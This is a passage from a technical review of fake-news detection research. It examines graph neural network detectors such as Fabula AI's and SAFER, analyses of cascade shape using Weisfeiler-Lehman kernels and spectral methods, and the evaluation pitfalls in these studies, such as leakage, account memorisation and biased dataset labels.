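where $p^{F}_{ij}$ is higher if $j$ has many followers, $p^{T}_{ij}$ is higher if $j$ posted recently, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. They measured the overlap between the new links and the original ones with the Jaccard index, which is the number of links in both versions divided by the number in either. For cascades of about 100 tweets or more, the average was below 0.2, so the two versions agreed on fewer than a third of their links.

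Random draws with the same settings also differed greatly from one another, so this shows only that another reasonable rule can give a very different tree, not that the 2018 rules are wrong. The assumption that people retweet from accounts they follow has also become less realistic. DeVerna and colleagues cite figures showing that at least half of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow.

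### How attention weighs the two kinds of link

Monti and colleagues' graph has one point for each tweet or retweet. A link joins two points if either author follows the other, or if the rules infer that the story spread from one to the other. Each link has four entries that record its type. For the barbecue post, with Cleo's path inferred wrongly, they are:

| Link | First follows second | Second follows first | Spread from first to second | Spread from second to first |
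|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana–Cleo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben–Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben–Dan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mistake about Cleo changes two entries but doesn't add or remove a link, because she follows both Ana and Ben. The first rule can only pick a pair of accounts if one already follows the other. So except where the second rule applies, the graph is a follow graph with marks on the links that the story probably travelled along. Follow ties can also connect tweets from different cascades, which lets the per-story version combine those cascades in one graph.

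The model is a graph attention network, and it computes each neighbour's weight from the type of link as well as from the two tweets. Leaving out a non-linear step, the score for tweet $i$ and its neighbour $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = a \cdot [\,W h_i,\; W h_j,\; r_{ij}\,],$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the tweets' features, $r_{ij}$ holds the four entries for the link, and $a$ and $W$ are learned weights. The network then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

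$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

Suppose that after training, a spreading link scores 1 higher than a link with only a follow tie, all else being equal. Cleo's tweet has two neighbours, Ana's with a score of 0 and Ben's with a score of 1. Their shares are 0.27 and 0.73, so Ben's features affect Cleo's point far more than Ana's do. If the rules had correctly linked Cleo to Ana, the shares would be reversed. An inferred path can therefore change the output even where it adds no link. The network's learned weights are unpublished, so it is unclear whether spreading links counted for more.

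After two rounds of this, the network averages over all the tweets and passes the result through two ordinary layers to get a score for "true" and one for "false". The inputs fall into four groups:

- **User profile:** language, location and other settings, creation date, verified status and the account's description of itself, as an average of its word embeddings.
- **User activity:** how many posts, likes and lists the account has.
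- **Network and spreading:** follow links, inferred paths, follower and friend counts, retweet times, the device used, and the replies, quotes, likes and retweets that the source tweet received.
- **Content:** the words and hashtags of the tweet, also as averaged embeddings.

### Scores per story and per cascade

The per-story test used five random splits of the stories, each with about 677 for training, 226 for tuning and 226 for testing. The ROC AUC of 92.7% is the average over the five splits, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

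That score is the chance of ranking a random false story above a random true one, not the share of stories classified correctly. The figure still circulated as a measure of accuracy, and Global University Venturing's *Twitter absorbs Fabula AI* reports that the company claimed 93% accuracy. A detector that called every story in this dataset true would be 83% accurate but have a ROC AUC of only 50%.

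For the per-cascade test, all cascades of a story stayed on the same side of the split, so no test cascade was about a story used in training. The ROC AUC was 88.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

This second score covers only cascades with at least six tweets. The average cascade had 2.79, and many consisted of one tweet that nobody retweeted, which gives the network one account's data and no links. In tests of several minimum sizes, performance improved until the minimum reached six, so smaller cascades were discarded. That left 5,976 of the 158,951 cascades, or about 4%.

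The 88.3% figure therefore cannot be assumed to hold for the other 96% of cascades, for which the paper's own test implies worse results. The large cascades matter more because they reach more people, and based on the published averages, they could contain up to about two-thirds of all the tweets. But most cascades on Twitter are tiny. DeVerna and colleagues had to leave out 84,221 of the roughly 126,000 cascades in the 2018 rumour data because they had no retweets.

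The per-story version has no minimum cascade size because it pools all of a story's cascades. It can use a hundred tweets that nobody retweeted, as long as they link to the same page.

### Profiles, links and text

In an ablation that removed the groups of inputs step by step, the user profile and network-and-spreading groups mattered most in both tests, and were enough for a ROC AUC of nearly 90%. All four groups helped in the per-story test. In the per-cascade test, removing the tweet text improved performance by 4%, so the 88.3% result comes from a network that didn't use it.

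They attribute this to the uneven distribution of cascades across stories. Fifteen stories produced 20% of the cascades, about 80 each, compared with about five for each of the other stories. Tweets that link to the same page tend to have similar wording. If 80 training cascades repeat one false headline, the network can classify them all correctly by memorising the headline, which doesn't help with test cascades about other stories. They used no regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) and suggest that adding it would help.

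This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. If it is right, the 4% reflects how they trained the network, not a lack of useful information in the text. They also encoded the text weakly, since averaging word embeddings discards word order and the network never received the linked article. They didn't compare their network with a strong text-based detector, so the study doesn't show how much the account graph would add to one.

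The ablation doesn't isolate graph structure either. The network-and-spreading group includes follower counts and posting devices, which describe accounts regardless of how they are connected. A detector could use these features to learn that certain kinds of account share false stories, without using any links between them. Finding out whether the shape of a cascade is enough on its own requires a separate test.

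Even the version without tweet text used some language, because the profile group includes self-descriptions and language settings. *Twitter buys tech start-up that claims to quickly spot fake news* (Puckett, 2019) quotes Fabula's homepage, which described the technology as "language and locale independent" and far more resilient to attack. In the research paper, both points are conjectures for future research.

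The 88.3% may also be somewhat too high, because the authors seem to have chosen the six-tweet minimum and the text-free version using results on the same five splits that produced this final score.

### Performance in the first hours

A detector that needs a full day of retweets would often be too late to limit the spread of a story. Researchers in one study therefore cut retweet cascades off at every hour from 0 to 24 after the first tweet and trained a separate network for each cutoff. The per-story ROC AUC passed 90% after about two hours and levelled off after about 15, when 86% of the spread had happened. The per-cascade score levelled off after about seven hours, when cascades had reached 91% of their final size on average.

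Performance jumped between hour 0, when the network had only the opening tweets, and hour 1. The paper interprets this as a sign that propagation matters, but the first hour also adds the profiles of everyone who retweeted. If Ben and Dan have profiles typical of people who share false stories, those profiles could improve the prediction even without a record of who retweeted from whom. Giving the network the retweeters' profiles but not the links between them would have separated the two explanations.

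Data leakage may also have inflated the early scores. The inputs include the number of retweets, likes and replies each source tweet received, and the paper doesn't mention cutting these counts off at the same hour as the cascade. If they were the totals on the day of download, the two-hour network had information about how popular the tweet later became.

Two hours is also probably enough only for stories that spread quickly. Every story here had attracted a fact-checker's attention, and the average story had 141 cascades.

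### Performance as the training data age

The splits described so far were random, so they mixed old and new stories. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) compares random and time-ordered splits for a related task, predicting how cascades develop. On the dataset it examines most closely, every method did better with the random split.

Monti and colleagues also ran a time-ordered test. They trained and tuned the network on the earliest 80% of stories, then tested it on successive, overlapping windows of the latest 20%. Per-story performance fell slightly, and only once the average test story was more than 180 days newer than the average training story. Per-cascade performance fell by 4% after 260 days. They attribute the per-story decline to changes in how stories spread and how users behave. They suggest that per-cascade performance fell so little because small graphs lead the network to learn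 simpler patterns, which are less accurate but last longer.

These results are encouraging but noisy. The average window had 73 stories, of which only about 12 would have been false. If one of those 12 moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the ROC AUC would drop by about 8 points, which is more than the decline the test was meant to measure. The test also covers only months, and Kim and colleagues later found larger losses when they ran time-ordered tests on other graph-based detectors.

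### The same accounts in training and test

The data are split by story, so the test stories are new, but the accounts that shared them may also appear in the training set. The paper doesn't report how many accounts appear in both sets. Its totals work out to an average of about 2.2 tweets per account, and the most active accounts probably shared many stories.

Unlike the 2017 network, this one has no separate weights for each account, so it can't directly store the fact that Ben shares false stories. But his account's creation date, self-description and follower count may together be unique to him. *You are your Metadata* (2018) trains classifiers to identify users from their account metadata. A network trained without regularisation could use the same kind of information to recognise people who often share false stories. *Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection*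 (2020) also considers the possibility of this shortcut in its own detector.

One of the paper's plots is consistent with this. The paper gives every account a credibility score, equal to the share of its stories that were true minus the share that were false, so an account with one true story and nine false ones gets −0.8. In the plot of the features that the network computed for each account, credible and non-credible accounts form separate clusters. The paper presents this as evidence that the network learned useful features, but the plot includes all the accounts in the study, so memorising the ones from training could produce similar clusters.

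The random splits therefore don't measure how well the detector works when a false story spreads among people who weren't in the training data, for example in another country.

The time-ordered test doesn't settle this, because the same people can share stories in both periods. In Karnam and colleagues' time-ordered split of GossipCop, 838 of the 1,094 test stories had more than half of their participating accounts in the training data too. Only 16 stories had none, too few to test separately. GNNs with account histories were 95–96% accurate on the 838 stories, and 85–91% accurate on those where some accounts, but no more than half, had appeared in training. Versions without the histories also did worse on the second group, falling from 92–94% to 80–86%, so those stories were harder for other reasons too. The histories still added about 5 points there, which suggests that they can help even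 when most of the accounts weren't in the training data. Monti and colleagues give no such breakdown for their data.

### What Twitter said about Fabula AI

Twitter announced on 3 June 2019 that it had bought Fabula, and described the company's staff as researchers who use graph deep learning "to detect network manipulation". They would begin by improving "the health of the conversation" and later work on spam and abuse. Twitter also expected their research to improve the timeline, recommendations and the experience of new users. It didn't mention fake news or misinformation in the announcement.

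Evanson wrote in *Twitter buys AI startup founded by Imperial academic to tackle fake news* that Twitter had bought Fabula AI to address the spread of fake news. Evanson was writing for Imperial College London, where Fabula's chief scientist, Michael Bronstein, was a professor. VentureBeat, in *Twitter acquires Fabula AI*, also emphasises misinformation, but judges that Twitter mainly wanted to hire the team, which joined Twitter's central machine-learning group. Twitter didn't disclose the price.

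Fabula's researchers later stated that Twitter was using their technology. The European Union had funded them, and its database of research results includes their report for the period up to February 2020, CORDIS's *Fake news detection in social networks using geometric deep learning*. The report states that Twitter was using the technology for "various challenges related to the platform health", but doesn't specify whether fake news was one of them. A report on a related grant from the end of 2021, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, mentions only that the fake-news technology was commercialised and that Twitter acquired it. Neither report confirms that Twitter ever ran the fake-news detector.

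In a 2020 post about its graph research, Twitter didn't mention a fake-news detector either. Its security example was a graph that connects users to their devices and IP addresses to find malicious behaviour. Twitter also wrote that many published GNNs had been tested only on modest graphs and were inadequate for its own, which often had hundreds of millions of points and billions of links. By comparison, Fabula's dataset had about 200,000 accounts.

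## Predicting truth from the shape of a cascade alone

*A Kernel of Truth* (Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes, 2020) tested whether the shape of a cascade alone can predict if a rumour is true. The study trained classifiers on retweet trees of fact-checked rumours, with the text, times and users' identities removed. Monti and colleagues never separated the shape of a cascade from information about the accounts in it.

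A cascade's shape alone gave an F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.16 for guessing. Adding a rough count of how many accounts each account follows raised the score to 0.77, but most of that improvement came from the counts rather than the links. A later analysis of the same rumours found that true and false cascades of equal size look almost the same.

### The 2018 rumour data

The rumours come from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the study from which Monti and colleagues borrowed their rules for inferring retweet paths. Vosoughi and colleagues searched Twitter from 2006 to 2017 for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites. They took the tweet that each reply was answering, collected all its retweets, and labelled the cascade with the fact-checkers' verdict. This gave them about 126,000 cascades, containing more than 4.5 million tweets by some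 3 million people.

They described each cascade with four measures:

- **Size** is the number of accounts.
- **Depth** is the number of steps in the longest chain of retweets.
- **Maximum breadth** is the largest number of accounts at the same distance from the original tweet.
- **Structural virality** is low when everyone retweets the source directly and high when the story travels along many branches.

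In the barbecue cascade, Ben and Cleo retweet from Ana and Dan retweets from Ben, so the cascade has a size of 4, a depth of 2 and a maximum breadth of 2.

False rumours scored higher on all four measures and spread faster. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. These findings are the source of the often-repeated claim that false news spreads "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth".

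The data included only tweets that somebody had replied to with a link to a fact-check, which could have favoured certain kinds of rumour. To test for this bias, three students investigated a separate sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered. The differences between true and false cascades were nearly identical to those in the original data.

### Two rounds of the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel

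Two trees can have the same size, depth and breadth but branch differently. To capture such differences, Rosenfeld and colleagues used the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which measures how similar two graphs are. It gives every account a tag, repeatedly extends each tag with the tags of the account's neighbours, and counts how often each tag occurs.

Suppose two more people retweet the barbecue post, Finn from Ana and Gia from Dan. Every account starts with the tag S if somebody retweeted from it and N if nobody did. In each round, an account's old tag is combined with its neighbours' old tags, sorted alphabetically, and each distinct combination gets a new letter, which becomes the account's new tag.

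| Account | Neighbours | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cleo, Finn | S | S + NNS = A | A + BDD = E |
| Ben | Ana, Dan | S | S + SS = B | B + AC = F |
| Dan | Ben, Gia | S | S + NS = C | C + BD = G |
| Cleo | Ana | N | N + S = D | D + A = H |
| Finn | Ana | N | N + S = D | D + A = H |
| Gia | Dan | N | N + S = D | D + C = I |

After the first round, Cleo, Finn and Gia still share a tag, because each of them retweeted from someone and nobody retweeted from them. The second round gives Gia a different tag, because Dan's position in the tree differs from Ana's. Each round takes in information from one step further away, as in a GNN, but the kernel records each pattern exactly, whereas a GNN blends the neighbours' numbers.

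The description of the cascade is the list of counts: three S and three N at the start, then one A, one B, one C and three D, then one each of E, F, G and I and two H. To compare two cascades $c$ and $c'$, the kernel multiplies their counts for each tag and adds up the products:

$$k(c,c') = \sum_{\sigma} n_\sigma(c)\, n_\sigma(c') ,$$

where $n_\sigma(c)$ is how often tag $\sigma$ occurs in $c$.

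Now suppose that only Ben had retweeted from Ana, that Cleo, Finn and Dan had all retweeted from Ben, and that Gia had still retweeted from Dan. This tree also has a size of 6, a depth of 3 and a maximum breadth of 3. It has the same starting tags, three S and three N, which contribute 9 + 9 = 18 to the kernel. The two trees share only C and D in the first round, which adds 1 + 9 = 10, and only Gia's tag in the second, which adds 1. The total is 29, whereas either tree compared with itself gives 38.

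Rosenfeld and colleagues skipped the comparison step and trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted tree classifiers directly on the counts. Logistic regression gives each count a weight and adds up the weighted counts. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, so they can also learn from combinations of counts.

For the shape-only test, each account's starting tag recorded roughly how many accounts had retweeted directly from that account. For the other version, the tag recorded roughly how many accounts that account follows on Twitter. Both counts were grouped into a few wide ranges so that a tag could not identify the account's owner.

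### What shape and follow counts each added

They kept only cascades with at least 600 accounts, a hundred times the minimum that Monti and colleagues used. Only 4% of the cascades had at least 25 accounts. They chose 600 after trying minimums from 200 to 800. Scores were poor at both ends of that range because small cascades had too little structure and a high minimum left too few cascades to learn from. Choosing the minimum by its results may have made the scores slightly too high.

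They also split the data by rumour, much as Monti and colleagues split theirs by story, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The classifiers had no access to account identities, so they could not memorise which accounts often share false stories, as the earlier detectors could have.

| Information about each cascade | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| Size, depth or another single measure | About 0.16 |
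| 32 such measures together | Little better |
| Shape, from the kernel | 0.27 |
| How many accounts of each follow-count range, without links | 0.68 |
| Follow counts and shape, from the kernel | 0.77 |

These are F1 scores for detecting true rumours, which made up only 14% of the cascades. The 0.16 for guessing only makes sense for this rare class, because a detector that labelled everything false would score over 0.9 on the false class. The 0.77 is therefore not comparable with a macro F1 or with the ROC AUC of Monti and colleagues.

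The simple measures failed even though Vosoughi and colleagues had found clear differences in the same data. A statistically solid difference between averages can still be useless for classifying one cascade, because the two groups overlap so much. As the paper describes it, the single-measure test also called a cascade false if its value was below a cutoff, although false cascades tended to be larger and deeper. But the classifiers that used all 32 measures could learn either direction, and they hardly did better.

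The shape-only classifier's precision and recall were both 0.27, so about one in four of the rumours it labelled true would be true, and it would miss about three-quarters of the true ones. The shape of a cascade therefore contains some information about whether a rumour is true, but not enough to act on.

Even this result may not depend on shape alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues discarded times and follow ties, but Vosoughi and colleagues had already used both to infer the trees. Someone who follows few accounts has few possible positions in an inferred tree, so the tree's shape could still reflect follow counts. The trees are also uncertain, since DeVerna and colleagues found that inferring them with another reasonable rule changes most of the links in cascades this large.

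### Why 0.77 is not a score for shape

Rosenfeld and colleagues present the 0.77 as evidence that "cascade topology is indeed informative of rumor veracity". They reason that the number of accounts someone follows is a property of the graph of who follows whom on all of Twitter. That is true, but it isn't a property of the cascade. If Ben follows 300 accounts, that number is the same in every cascade he joins, wherever he is in the tree.

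The paper's experiment with the number of rounds shows how much this matters. With zero rounds, the kernel ignores the links and only counts how many accounts fall into each range of follow counts, yet the boosted trees scored 0.68. Two rounds raised the score to 0.77, and a third lowered it slightly. Logistic regression gained almost nothing from extra rounds. The best result was 0.61 above guessing, and 0.52 of that gain was available from follow counts alone, which are a signal of account identity even without names.

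The remaining 0.09 depends on the links, but it comes from patterns such as "an account that follows few people retweeted from one that follows many", which combine structure with the kind of account. Separating their effects would require keeping the accounts and rewiring the links between them, as later studies of other detectors do.

It is less clear why follow counts are so useful. Vosoughi and colleagues compared five characteristics of the people who spread true and false rumours: followers, accounts followed, activity, verified status and time on Twitter. The two groups differed most in the number of accounts they followed, with spreaders of false rumours following fewer. The share of people who followed fewer than a given number of accounts differed between the groups by at most 13.6 percentage points.

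A gap of 13.6 points would hardly help to classify one person. But in a cascade of 600 unrelated people, chance would typically move such a share by only about 2 points, so the gap would stand out. People who spread the same rumour aren't unrelated, so the real separation is smaller. The median follow count alone did no better than guessing, so the useful information is presumably in the whole distribution of counts. The researchers also tried to find out which patterns mattered, but models trained on different random splits relied on different ones, and many of those were plain counts without links.

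Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a method like theirs should be hard to fool, because changing a cascade's shape means influencing many honest users. This argument is stronger for the version that scored 0.27, because anyone can, in a few minutes, change how many accounts they follow, though a manipulator could do this only for accounts they control.

The researchers also cut the cascades off at different times. After 24 hours, when the cascades had reached 57% of their eventual accounts, the boosted trees achieved 89% of their full score, or about 0.69. After an hour, they already beat all the simple measures computed on complete cascades. But these cascades went on to reach 600 accounts, which nobody could have known after an hour. The researchers don't present their method as a fake-news detector, and say that a practical one should use text and everything else available.

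### True and false cascades of equal size

Larger cascades are usually also deeper and broader, so depth and breadth are not independent evidence that false news spreads differently from true news. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the 2018 data using subsamples in which the true and false cascades had the same sizes. The differences in depth, breadth and speed that Vosoughi and colleagues had reported almost entirely disappeared.

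A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the number of people who retweet from each sharer of a story follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts of independent events) with mean $R$. If $R$ is 0.9 for a false story and 0.8 for a true one, their cascades average 10 and 5 accounts. The false story also has, on average, about three times as many sharers ten steps from the source, since $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35 and $0.8^{10}$ is about 0.11. Its cascade therefore tends to look deeper, even though people pass both stories on in the same way.

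The probability of a particular tree with $n$ accounts, in which $k_i$ people retweet from account $i$, is

$$P(\text{tree}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{-R}R^{k_i}}{k_i!} = e^{-nR}\,R^{\,n-1} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k_i!} .$$

The second step works because everyone except the source retweeted from exactly one person, so the $k_i$ add up to $n-1$. $R$ now appears only in the factor $e^{-nR}R^{n-1}$, which is the same for every tree of size $n$. So among cascades with 100 accounts, each shape is exactly as likely for the true story as for the false one, and a classifier given only the shape could do no better than guessing.

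Follower counts vary widely on Twitter, so this formula doesn't hold exactly there. But Juul and Ugander's result is close to what it predicts, and they conclude that true and false news differ mainly in "infectiousness", the rate at which people pass a story on. This fits the 2018 study's finding that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, after adjusting for the original tweeter's followers, activity, account age and verified status.

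When they applied their method to cascades of videos, images, news and petitions, the differences in shape between these types persisted among cascades of equal size. A weak test is therefore unlikely to explain why they found almost no difference between true and false news.

So false stories do spread "farther", in the sense that they are more likely to reach a large audience. That mostly explains why they also spread "faster", "deeper" and "more broadly". Ugander concluded in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that warning users about stories that have come through long chains of retweets would slow true and false news equally. He preferred measures that make people less likely to pass on false stories, such as prompting them to think about accuracy before they share.

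The result is compatible with the 0.27. Juul and Ugander compared a handful of overall measures, while the kernel counts small patterns that those measures can miss. Rosenfeld and colleagues also didn't match cascades by size. Their minimum of 600 accounts still leaves cascades of 600 and 60,000 in the same test, and the kernel's counts add up to the size of the tree. Some of the 0.11 gain over guessing could therefore come from size combined with other features, even though size alone didn't help.

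### Replies to the equal-size result

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, studied individual retweets instead of whole cascades. They used 3.7 million retweets from the 2018 data and modelled how many further retweets each one attracted, controlling for the user's followers and activity. Sharing fell with each step away from the source, but less for false rumours than for true ones. It also fell as a rumour got older, and this drop was larger for false rumours.

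In response to Juul and Ugander, they added a control for cascade size, comparing retweets only within cascades of the same size, and the differences remained. If people's willingness to share does fall more slowly along a chain of false retweets, then $R$ is not constant, and false cascades should be somewhat deeper than true ones of the same size.

This is a good reason not to read "almost entirely" as "entirely". But with 3.7 million observations, a regression can detect effects too small to see in a cascade's overall shape, and far too small to use for classifying cascades. The two findings are compatible if false news cascades have a slightly different shape, but the difference is of little use to a detector.

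Bourbon and Murimi (2022), in *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion*, accept the result and explain it by arguing that people share news largely as they share gossip, for social reasons and without much concern for whether it is true, so true and false stories should travel by similar routes. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why false news is shared more, and suggest that false news may be more unusual or striking. The 2018 study found some evidence for this. False rumours differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

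Some later work on detection cites only part of the result. *Tracking evolving communities in fake news cascades using temporal graphs* (2026) argues for modelling structure on the grounds that Juul and Ugander showed cascades of similar size can differ substantially in structure. They did find this for videos and petitions, but when they compared true and false news, which is the comparison that matters for fake-news detection, cascades of similar size had similar structures.

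### The 2026 spectral study

*Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (Cai and Zafarani, May 2026) describes shape differently, using the eigenvalues of a cascade's Laplacian matrix. The Laplacian is $L = D - A$, where the matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two posts are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each post's number of links. Its eigenvalues are the numbers $\mu$ for which $Lx = \mu x$ for some non-zero vector $x$. The second-smallest eigenvalue tends to be low for trees with long branches and high for compact ones.

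Eigenvalues can distinguish trees that look the same on the usual measures. The paper gives two nine-post trees with the same depth, maximum breadth and structural virality but different second-smallest eigenvalues, 0.166 and 0.198.

The study controls for cascade size in one part but not in another. The part that does compares the eigenvalues of fake and real news within groups of similarly sized cascades, using 2,761 cascades from the Chinese platform Weibo. Real news usually had the higher second-smallest eigenvalue, which means its trees were more compact. Another eigenvalue, which is high when some posts attract many direct responses, was usually higher for fake news in small cascades but for real news in large ones. The authors rightly warn against concluding, without accounting for size, that fake news spreads more broadly.

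This suggests that some difference in shape remains after a rough adjustment for size, apparently contrary to Juul and Ugander. However, the "real" posts in the Weibo data were never rumours, and more than half of the events relate to COVID-19. The difference could be between rumours and ordinary posts rather than between false and true rumours.

The classifiers, in contrast, had access to cascade size, because both the spectral features and the 32 conventional measures they were compared with include the number of posts or something close to it. Removing the spectral features about scale changed accuracy by less than half a point, but this isn't a proper control because several of the remaining features also depend on size.

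The classifiers had little success. On Weibo, those using spectral features were 59.4% accurate and those using conventional features 59.7%, while labelling every cascade false would be 54.8% accurate. On a Twitter dataset with four classes (true, false and unverified rumours, and non-rumours), the best accuracy was 33.6%, compared with 26.8% for always choosing the largest class. The cascades in both datasets were much smaller than those of Rosenfeld and colleagues, with a median of 20 posts on Weibo and 14 on Twitter.

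To see what their classifier had learned about shape, Cai and Zafarani also held the number of posts fixed and moved one end post at a time to wherever this most increased the predicted probability of fake news. One tree grew from a depth of 2 to a depth of 5 and became lopsided, as the 2018 findings would suggest. But some moves that added depth lowered the probability, and so did some that added breadth. Because the number of posts was fixed, these changes in probability reflect shape, but they come from a classifier that was wrong about four times in ten.

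## Learning from communities of accounts that share the same articles

A sharing graph links each account to everything it has shared, so it can show that the people spreading a story have also shared false stories before. The shape of a cascade can't show this, because a cascade covers a single story. Chandra, Mishra and colleagues used a sharing graph in SAFER, a detector they describe in *Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection* (2020). They added follow links between the accounts and combined the result with a language model's encoding of the article.

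On celebrity gossip, SAFER reached an F1 of 94.7 out of 100 on fake articles, compared with 68.6 for text alone. On health news, it gained about 4 points. The gain on gossip depends heavily on accounts that shared hundreds of articles.

### The gossip and health datasets

The gossip articles come from *FakeNewsNet* (2018), a collection that many later studies also use. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues built it by taking articles with a known verdict and searching Twitter for posts about them. It has two parts, PolitiFact and GossipCop, each named after a fact-checking site. Chandra and colleagues used GossipCop because it is much larger. Their health articles came from a separate dataset, HealthStory.

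| Dataset | Fake | Real | What counts as fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 432 | 624 | Political news that fact-checkers rated false |
| GossipCop | 5,323 | 16,817 | Celebrity news rated below 5 out of 10 |
| HealthStory | 472 | 1,218 | Health news rated below 3 out of 5 |

The website GossipCop mostly debunked stories, and nearly 90% of its ratings were below 5. To get enough real articles, Shu and colleagues used one outlet, E! Online, and counted everything it published as real. This brings back the problem of source labels, because a detector can identify real articles by recognising E! Online or its regular audience.

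The tweet counts suggest that this audience is unusual. On GossipCop, 80,137 accounts posted the real articles in 876,967 tweets, or about 11 per account, while 265,155 accounts posted the fake articles, at about 2 tweets per account. On PolitiFact, the averages were about 1.6 for real articles and 1.7 for fake ones. Fan accounts or automated feeds that repost most of an outlet's articles would produce this pattern, though Shu and colleagues don't discuss it.

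The fake articles have a different weakness. GossipCop often didn't link to the story it was debunking, so the researchers searched Google for it, using the site's headline without the denial. For example, they dropped the "NOT" from "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report". This kind of search can return the wrong page. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) gives an example of a FakeNewsNet article whose content hardly supports its "unreliable" label. It also found that the words most typical of unreliable articles were mostly celebrity names, while words such as "season" and "awards" were typical of reliable ones. A text model can therefore classify some articles correctly from their topic alone.

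"Fake" means something different in HealthStory. Dai, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Ginger Cannot Cure Cancer*, collected reviews from HealthNewsReview.org, a project that assessed health stories in the main US media. At least two reviewers checked each story against ten criteria, such as whether it discussed costs, quantified harms and used independent sources. The score is proportional to the number of criteria met, so a story that fails half of them gets about 2.5 and counts as fake, even if every sentence in it is true. Stories by the Associated Press averaged 3.87 and those by WebMD 2.82, so even some respectable outlets averaged below the threshold.

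### One graph for follows and shares

SAFER's graph has a point for every account and every article. One kind of link joins an account to each article it has shared, and another joins two accounts if either follows the other. Suppose the barbecue post contains the URL of an article that SAFER has to classify. Ben and Dan have links to the earlier false article, Cleo has one to the true article, and follow links connect all three and Ana.

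SAFER initially represents each article as a list of zeros and ones that records which words it contains. It represents each account the same way, with a one for every word in any article the account has shared, so Ben starts with the vocabulary of the false article and Cleo with that of the true one. Unlike Monti and colleagues, the SAFER researchers used no profile information. They consider this an ethical advantage, because the model can't learn to associate a location, race or gender with sharing false news.

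A GNN then updates these lists. Chandra and colleagues tried seven kinds, and the relational graph convolutional network (relational GCN) had the highest score on GossipCop. An ordinary GCN treats follows and shares alike, whereas the relational version learns separate weights for each type of link $r$:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W_0 h_v + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{c_{v,r}} \sum_{u \in N_r(v)} W_r h_u\Big).$$

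Here $N_r(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$ through links of type $r$, $c_{v,r}$ is a scaling factor such as the number of these neighbours, $W_0$ and $W_r$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function.

To see the effect, shrink each list to one number, ignore $\sigma$, and give the false article a 1 and the true article a 0. Ben and Dan start at 1, and Ana and Cleo at 0. Suppose the learned weights are 0.6 for shares, 0.2 for follows and 0.2 for an account's own number. Ben's new number is

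$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times \tfrac{0+0+1}{3} + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.87 .$$

Dan gets 1.00, and Ana and Cleo get 0.10 each. Most of Ben's number comes from the article he shared, and very little comes from his follow ties. If follows proved more informative than shares, training could reverse the weights.

SAFER uses two such rounds, so an account's vector can include information from articles that its neighbours shared. To describe a new article, SAFER averages the vectors of the accounts that shared it, which gives 0.52 in the example.

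The text goes through RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of general text. The researchers trained it further on their labelled articles and took one vector from it to summarise the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each article. SAFER puts the text vector and the account vector side by side and passes them to logistic regression, which is a simple form of late fusion. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the article is fake, then

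$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_t \cdot s_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_g \cdot u_i ,$$

where $s_t$ is the text vector, $u_1,\dots,u_m$ are the vectors of the $m$ accounts that shared the article, and $b$, $w_t$ and $w_g$ are learned.

The GNN computes a score for each account, and the last term is the average of these scores. SAFER's final step is therefore a vote among the sharers, much like the one Tacchini and colleagues took among people who liked a Facebook post. SAFER adds the text score to this vote, so unlike the joining layer of the 2017 network, it can't learn that a phrase matters only when certain people share it.

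### Scores with and without the accounts

Chandra and colleagues trained on 70% of the articles, tuned on 10% and tested on 20%. They left the test articles out of the graph during training. During testing, they gave SAFER the accounts that had shared each article, so the scores don't apply to articles that no one has shared yet.

They compared it with text alone and with two detectors that used no text. One was a plain vote that labeled an article fake if the accounts that shared it had, on average, shared more fake articles than real ones. The other was the relational GCN with random numbers in place of the articles' words. The last row is a baseline calculated from the proportion of fake articles in each dataset, 23% and 28%.

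| Detector | GossipCop | HealthStory |
|---|---|---|
| Text (RoBERTa) | 68.6 | 57.5 |
| Plain vote by sharers' past behaviour | 77.2 | 8.2 |
| Graph without text | 89.7 | 46.3 |
| Graph and text (SAFER) | 94.7 | 61.7 |
| Every article called fake | 37 | 44 |

On GossipCop, data on who shared an article was far more useful than the article's text. Even the plain vote, which learns only each account's record, beat RoBERTa by almost 9 points. The choice of text model made little difference. With a much simpler convolutional network, text alone scored 66.7 and text combined with sharing data scored 93.5.

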